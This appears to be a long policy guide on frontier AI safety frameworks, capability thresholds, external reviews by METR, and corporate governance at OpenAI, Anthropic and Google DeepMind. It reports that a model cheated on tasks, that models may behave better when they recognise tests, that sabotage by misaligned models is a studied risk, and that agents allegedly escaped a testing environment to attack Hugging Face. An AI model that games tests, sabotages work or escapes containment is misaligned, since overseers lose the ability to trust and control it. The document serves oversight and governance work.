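If progress doubles to 8 points a month just after the April test, the model passes 80 in the middle of May, about six weeks before the safeguard is ready. This happens even though the developer followed its rule exactly, because the rule was based on progress continuing at its past rate.

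| Situation | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| The original example | 16 points |
| Tests every week | 13 points |
| Safeguard takes six weeks to install | 10 points |
| Score rises 8 points a month | 32 points |
| Tests every six months | 36 points |

Testing weekly reduces the margin by only 3 points, because most of the margin comes from the time it takes to install the safeguard. A developer worried about fast progress would gain more by building part of the safeguard in advance. It should also recalculate the margin after every test, using the fastest recent rate of progress, or a faster one if it expects AI to speed up its research.

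In practice, margins need some extra room because scores have measurement error, results take time to analyse, and a new model may be much more capable than the last one. Testers may also fail to find everything the model can do. If better prompting would add 5 points to a model's score, the model is 5 points closer to the threshold than it appears. But a very wide margin may set off alarms for models that are nowhere near dangerous, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

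Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between current models and a threshold. After a year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and that it had finished its latest round three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

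In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect the results. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, while still requiring one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic argued that the shorter schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. That is a fair reason, but longer intervals call for a larger buffer, and Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer at the same time.

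Some companies save effort by using a simple test to decide when to run a more demanding one. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark. Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous abilities during and after a model's initial training, and examines the model more deeply if it finds them. This approach works only if scores on the simple test tend to rise before the dangerous ability appears, so an outsider should ask for evidence that they do.

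### Choosing the safeguard and deciding what happens if it isn't ready

A framework can list specific controls or describe what the controls must achieve. A list is easier to check, but attackers adapt and lists go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic relaxed its detailed requirements and focused on outcomes instead. Its 2026 policy goes further by recommending that, for future levels of AI ability, developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic found that lists were too rigid, but an argument gives the company much more room to judge its own work.

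OpenAI's version 2 takes a useful middle course by having staff choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. That level still has to be demanding. Under xAI's framework, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On MASK, a test of honesty, the model could pass if it was dishonest less than half the time. Both limits are equally precise, but the second would let a model pass even if it lied in 49% of cases.

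A safety framework should name the role that decides whether a model moves to its next stage, and require a written decision before it does. If the framework says only that "leadership will review," employees can't tell whose approval is missing. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, while Amazon and Microsoft leave it to senior executives.

The hardest clause to write covers what happens when a model is ready before its safeguards. Under its framework, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, must restrict deployment if it can't reach the required level of protection for a deployed model, and must pause further development of the model's abilities if it can't secure the weights well enough.

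Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. METR's comparison quotes the policy's steps, which let Anthropic use temporary measures if they gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would replace a deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also not train equally or more capable models until the required security was in place. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promises to pause, but these steps remain a good model for a drafter because each follows from a specific failure.

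Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. On its own, this clause would let work resume once the safeguards were written down, even if they weren't in place. Another passage does require safeguards during development, but adding "and installed" after "specified" would be safer.

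Google DeepMind's version 3.0 leaves more discretion. It gives examples of when the risk from a model would be acceptable, such as when the model's security matches that of other models with similar abilities or risks. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with equally poor security.

A company can pause without a rule requiring it. Scripps News reported that in November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of its policy allows such a pause, but requires a delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. An outsider would have struggled to predict the pause from the policy's text.

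### What reviewers changed in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI tested whether a copy of gpt-oss, retrained to be as dangerous as possible, would reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) was one of three outside reviewers of the experiment, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same experiment on an older model, o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session. The reviewers then sent recommendations, and OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss and reported what it had adopted. It accepted only advice that concerned testing for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

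METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on all three of the other biology tests. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

The checks led OpenAI to make several changes. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. It also retrained the dangerous copy on procedures with deliberate errors, which gave it a better chance of doing well. Finally, it added a test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories, adapted so that models could not find the answers online. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High.

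OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one it considered partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of six for extra tests, perhaps because the tests were harder to finish in 14 days.

In the model card, its public technical description of gpt-oss, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It explained why it had rejected the other three:

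- Reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- Reviewers suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning.
- Reviewers asked whether an open model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

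These reasons are specific enough for another expert to dispute, which makes them much more useful than a general statement that OpenAI considered all feedback.

METR had less success with its most important question, how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. At OpenAI's request, METR also removed a comparison with a confidential draft from its discussion of this point, though it says its conclusions did not change.

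The review improved the measurements but left the rule for interpreting them private. METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. An adviser should ask for this at the start, because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always justify its decision.

### Government testers and quick repairs

OpenAI's work with the UK and US government institutes in 2025, which it described that September, focused more on finding and fixing weaknesses than on the method. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and continued testing it after release. The center reported two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

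The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May. The teams met regularly, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response while testing continued, so the testers could influence more than one launch.

This is OpenAI's own account, and a fast repair doesn't rule out similar weaknesses. But the process is worth copying. Testers who see the system early can learn how it works before the deadline, and regular meetings help engineers reproduce a problem. A framework can support such work by naming the person who receives reports, setting a deadline for repairs and requiring the testers to try again afterwards, so that the company isn't the only judge of whether the repair worked.

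### Vague thresholds and tests without consequences

A threshold can be vague even when it contains numbers. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by writing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold, because the developer does the extra work once it can no longer confidently rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

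A threshold is of little use if nothing happens when a model crosses it. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently was a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require new protections. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first chose, did not justify the stronger safeguards. That may be right, but the company now has to do less in response to the same test result.

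An adviser can find such gaps by going through the framework and writing down, for every test, what the company must do if the result is bad. The adviser can also check whether the verbs require action or only permit it. Under xAI's framework, for example, the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would make a catastrophe materially more likely, so an employee who wanted to insist on a shutdown could not rely on that sentence.

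### Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, but a revision can also remove a promise shortly before it would apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 for the company's models at the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A developer that keeps such a promise always knows which signs of risk to look for next.

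In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news article published the same day, pointed out that the company had not defined ASL-4, despite promising to.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After the article appeared, it added, correctly, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, including one for substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. But the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and Obsolete found that these were missing.

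Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. It now states this plainly in its policy's changelog, and explains that thresholds do not naturally come grouped in levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. At the time, however, the summary on its website called the March changes minor clarifications and mentioned the new promise but not the old one. Readers had to open a marked-up PDF to learn that the old promise had been removed.

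Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, days before it first applied to a model. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its restrictions than by stealing it, and that few employees would be able to steal it. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company changed its mind about the threat or could not meet the standard in time.

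Laws now address part of this problem. California requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog and for at least one risk level that the model has not yet reached, which is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023. Anthropic's reporting has also become clearer. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the reworded thresholds for AI research and novel weapons.

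An outsider reviewing a revision should compare the full texts rather than rely on the developer's summary, and ask what each deleted promise would have required of the next model. Readers prompted the April 2026 clarification, which made a threshold easier to apply. But the March 2025 change removed work that Anthropic would otherwise have had to finish before releasing Claude Opus 4.

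## Designing who decides, who checks and how staff raise concerns

Every safety framework leaves some decisions to people, and the executives who make them are usually also responsible for the company's sales. A developer can't remove this conflict of interest entirely, but it can decide in advance who may delay a launch, who warns the board if management has misjudged a risk, and where employees can go if their manager won't listen.

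### The three-lines model

Companies in finance and aviation often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted the idea to AI developers:

- The first line consists of the teams that build the model. They own its risks, so the head of a research project has to find out what could go wrong and reduce it.
- The second line is a risk function, usually under a chief risk officer. It gives the first line expert help and challenges its work.
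- The third line is internal audit, a team that checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board of directors, not to the chief executive.

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they oversee. A chief risk officer might tell them that a new model passed its safety tests. The head of internal audit might add that the people who trained the model also chose the tests and interpreted the results.

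Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that internal auditors could look for dangerous abilities that nobody tests for, question convenient interpretations of test results, and check whether the company follows its safety framework. Because a pause costs so much, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, so auditors would need to attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents.

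As of 2024, public information suggested that the leading developers had no internal audit function, chief risk officer or board risk committee. Big technology companies have internal auditors, but Schuett found that these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. A company like Google can train its existing auditors, while a younger one like OpenAI has to build a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses who should staff such a team, given the need to balance secrecy against independence, and how often it can audit without slowing the company down too much.

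The evidence for the three-lines model is limited. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a small survey of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit.

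The model can also fail in predictable ways. The risk function may see only what the builders choose to show it, or grow too close to them. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume another has dealt with a problem. AI developers are probably more exposed than banks to the first failure, because few people outside the team that trained a new AI model understand it well.

Experts supported these arrangements before most developers had them. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, academia, civil society and elsewhere to rate 50 practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Fifty-one specialists responded, though some skipped optional questions.

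| Practice | Agreed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | 51 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 51 |
| Require at least two people for critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 81.1% | 37 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |
| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 77.8% | 36 |

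On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the practices were things AI companies already did or planned to do, and agreeing did not commit respondents to anything. The list also left out whistleblower protection, which came up only when respondents suggested additions.

### Ethics boards

Some companies have also set up ethics boards, often with outside experts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, its resources, and how it makes decisions, including whether those decisions bind the company.

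Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it because people objected to some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. Then the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Advisory board members can embarrass a company by resigning, but only once. A right to review plans before the company announced them would have given Axon's board more influence with little burden on the company.

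An ethics board can also do harm if the company's own teams become less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

### A contested release

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent on Friday. Under the developer's safety framework, the agent's monitor must catch at least 95% of staged attempts to act without permission. In the final test it caught 176 of 200, or 88%. The safety lead objects to the release, and the product head replies that most of the missed attempts were trivial and that a rival will launch a similar agent next week.

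It is better for a safety lead's objection to put a launch on hold automatically, because the product head, who has the most reason to hurry, then has to persuade someone to lift the hold. If the safety lead can only give advice, the launch goes ahead unless someone persuades the chief executive to stop it. The hold should apply only on specific grounds, such as a missed safeguard target, or the safety lead will come under pressure to stop using it.

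The product head takes the case to the chief executive, who may lift the hold but must give written reasons to the board's risk committee and wait 72 hours. During that time, the safety lead can appeal directly to the committee, which can extend the hold, require changes or let the launch proceed. In this case, the committee allows a release to 500 customers with the agent's riskiest permissions switched off, and orders a new test within two weeks.

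The company should keep a record of:

- the test result and the target, with the date on which staff set the target
- the objection, in the safety lead's own words
- the product head's reply
- who made each decision and why
- what finding would make the company withdraw the agent

Internal audit checks that the committee received the complete record, since a summary by management might understate the objection. It gives no opinion on whether to launch. It can also compare cases over a year to see whether the chief executive lifts every hold.

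Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an adviser to either company should ask whether an objection delays a launch by itself or only if those executives agree with it.

Objections sometimes succeed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, The Korea Times, 2026). A record like the one above would also show who had argued for the release, and so how much resistance the objectors overcame.

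### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its for-profit business, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own criteria. The two states had a say because they oversee how charities use their assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

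The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company, found that only two of the 11 do not. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director, and the company appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

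The committee's power to halt a release is still largely untested in public. Beaumont's report on GPT-6.1 Astra credits researchers' concerns, and it was Jain who explained the decision.

In November 2026, California sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The court has yet to test these claims. If they are true, the committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because nobody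 in a position to warn it had recognised the problem.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement in early October 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. The Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, common shareholders two and preferred shareholders one. But one of the Trust's seats was vacant, which left it without a majority. If its three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

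The November share offering changed the formal balance of power over Anthropic's board. The Trust now elects three directors outright. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the vote in those elections through a single special share. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

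The seventh director could break a tie. The Trust nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to the appointment or removal, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic can do this because the Trust's power exempts the company from Nasdaq's usual independence rule. The filing still describes the Trust as electing a majority of the board, but the founders may be able to block the director who would give it that majority.

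The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the directors it elects. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which gains control only once enough founders have left.

The Trust's share gives the trustees no financial stake in Anthropic, which helps their independence. It is less clear whether they have the right expertise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with that background could still do the job if they had their own technical staff or regular access to METR's team inside the company.

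The Trust has used its power to elect directors. Two of the directors it elected, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee, which gives the Trust some influence over who monitors the company's risks. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

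### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. According to Schuett, its Responsibility and Safety Council was, as of 2024, mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council deals with risks from more powerful future systems. Under the February 2025 version of the company's safety framework, a model that triggers an alert needs a response plan, which one of these councils or a Google compliance council must approve.

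On paper, that gives the councils more than an advisory role. But Google can redesign them without asking a state official or an independent trust. Schuett and colleagues note that an earlier body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An outsider could judge whether the current councils have real influence by asking how many response plans they have sent back and what changed as a result.

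### How employees raise concerns

All these bodies depend on someone telling them about problems. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer needs a way to report the concern without going through the research lead. Internal audit can provide one because it doesn't answer to management. An independent ethics board could do the same, and could also advise the engineer to get a lawyer.

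A route for staff to raise concerns has to be confidential. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned, an investigation into his conduct gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

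An outsider reviewing how staff can raise concerns at a company should read its exit agreements and share plans as well as its whistleblowing policy. A non-disclosure agreement can reasonably protect trade secrets and customers' data, but it should state plainly that staff may still report safety concerns to the board and the authorities. Employees should not lose shares for criticising the company.

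Former employees can sometimes take concerns to authorities with power over the company. In April 2025, Page Hedley and nine other former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to block the company's planned restructuring, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. Six months later, the two states accepted a revised plan with conditions. Other groups had also lobbied them, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed.

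### Legal protection

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company can't retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

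The act does not list journalists, campaign groups or external assessors among the people an employee may tell. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The act would protect a safety employee who took evidence about this to the attorney general, but not one who took it to the Midas Project.

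The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. If an employer penalizes someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. In some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act, the directive also protects people who go public. It will probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

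### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A week later, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

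The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and didn't specify what he had done. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers add that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

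The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had tolerated some open criticism. Three weeks before the dismissals, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that it allowed him to say so. But a company that fires someone for breaking a clear policy should be able to tell that person which policy they broke and when. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a disclosure rule by giving an assessor information the assessor needed.

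Employees had reason to expect more care, because 15 state attorneys general had called on OpenAI in August to protect staff from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The researchers appealed to the Safety and Security Committee only after they had lost their jobs. A better procedure would give employees written reasons for dismissal and, for anyone who works with external assessors, let a board committee review the dismissal before it takes effect.

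Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower in scope than METR had proposed. The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff is harder to measure, because an assessor may never learn what nervous employees chose not to mention.

Assessors can reduce the danger to the employees who help them. Before the work starts, they should have the developer name these contacts and state in writing what each may share. If a request falls outside those terms, the assessor should take it to the company rather than press the employee to decide. A log of authorised exchanges would help a contact answer a vague accusation, but it should leave out confidential complaints, which could expose whoever made them. Assessors also need more than one contact, and should report publicly if the developer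 removes one during the assessment.

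## Reviewing a company's written case that its risks are low

An assessor with good access and reliable contacts still needs something specific to check, often a document in which the developer argues that its models pose little risk.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Arguments support the claim, and evidence such as test results and monitoring records supports the arguments. In the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out eight numbered claims. The third was that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four smaller claims support it:

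- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a flaw is unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these models actually received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

None of the four is enough by itself to support "very unlikely." Anthropic has to combine them, which works only if they are reasonably independent of one another.

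METR has publicly reviewed more of these documents than anyone else. For each major claim, it asks whether the developer presented the evidence clearly and included everything easy to provide, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim, given everything it knows. It judges the last two separately because a claim can be true but poorly supported. METR then grades its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim that supports it, and a critical one probably undermines the conclusion itself.

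Evidence can be accurate and still not support the argument. Anthropic once cited how easily people could trick Claude Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that being easy to fool is almost no evidence about ability. A claim can also be too vague to test, as when Anthropic wrote about "complex" tasks without saying how complex.

Missing assumptions are harder to spot. When Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies, METR noticed that the argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards. METR wanted Anthropic to list the assumption that no other major developer was doing this among the claims its conclusion depended on.

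### Why reviewers look first for shared causes

Suppose a harmful action has to get past three defences, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that all three defences rely on the same logging system, and that the system is down in 2% of cases. All three then fail at once. In the other 98% they fail independently, as before:

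0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

The risk is now 21 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the logging system. Adding more defences of the same kind hardly helps.

| Situation | Chance that every defence fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent defences | 0.1% |
| Three defences with a shared cause of failure in 2% of cases | 2.1% |
| A fourth defence with the same shared cause | 2.01% |
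| Three defences, with the shared cause cut to 1% of cases | 1.1% |

Testing the defences one at a time would probably not reveal the problem. Each would fail in 11.8% of cases instead of 10%, and about two extra failures in 100 trials could easily be chance. A reviewer therefore has to ask how the developer built the defences and whether they depend on the same software, data or assumption.

Evidence can have shared causes too. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a dozen reassuring test results may all be too favourable for the same reason. This was one of METR's main concerns about Opus 4.6.

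### The 2025 pilot and the Opus 4.6 review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was practice for possible future obligations.

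METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft of the report, Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from the company's alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that it had not withheld any information researchers would consider essential. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published the review.

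In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Over two months of such exchanges, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about what its tests could rule out.

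The next report reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed with the conclusion but raised two major objections. METR thought the alignment tests were weaker evidence than Anthropic believed, partly because the model still sometimes cheated on tasks. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its staff. METR said it was more confident in its assessment because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

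Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Because Anthropic staff had also done a basic check of those tasks by hand, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. That made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

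Anthropic also revised the report. METR (2026) reviewed the February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and expected the public version to have the same content as the revision.

### The May 2026 review of research automation

In its February risk report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument.

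By then most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster research. The questions were a large part of the problem, because the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand, so sixteen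 people could all have chosen it while considering the danger quite likely.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have steered people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the people who gave low answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

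METR's grades show where the case broke down.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | — | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
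| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | — | Agrees |

The most important objection, in the second row, is that AI might speed up research enormously even if it cannot fully automate it, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR also wanted an argument, preferably with data, for treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology.

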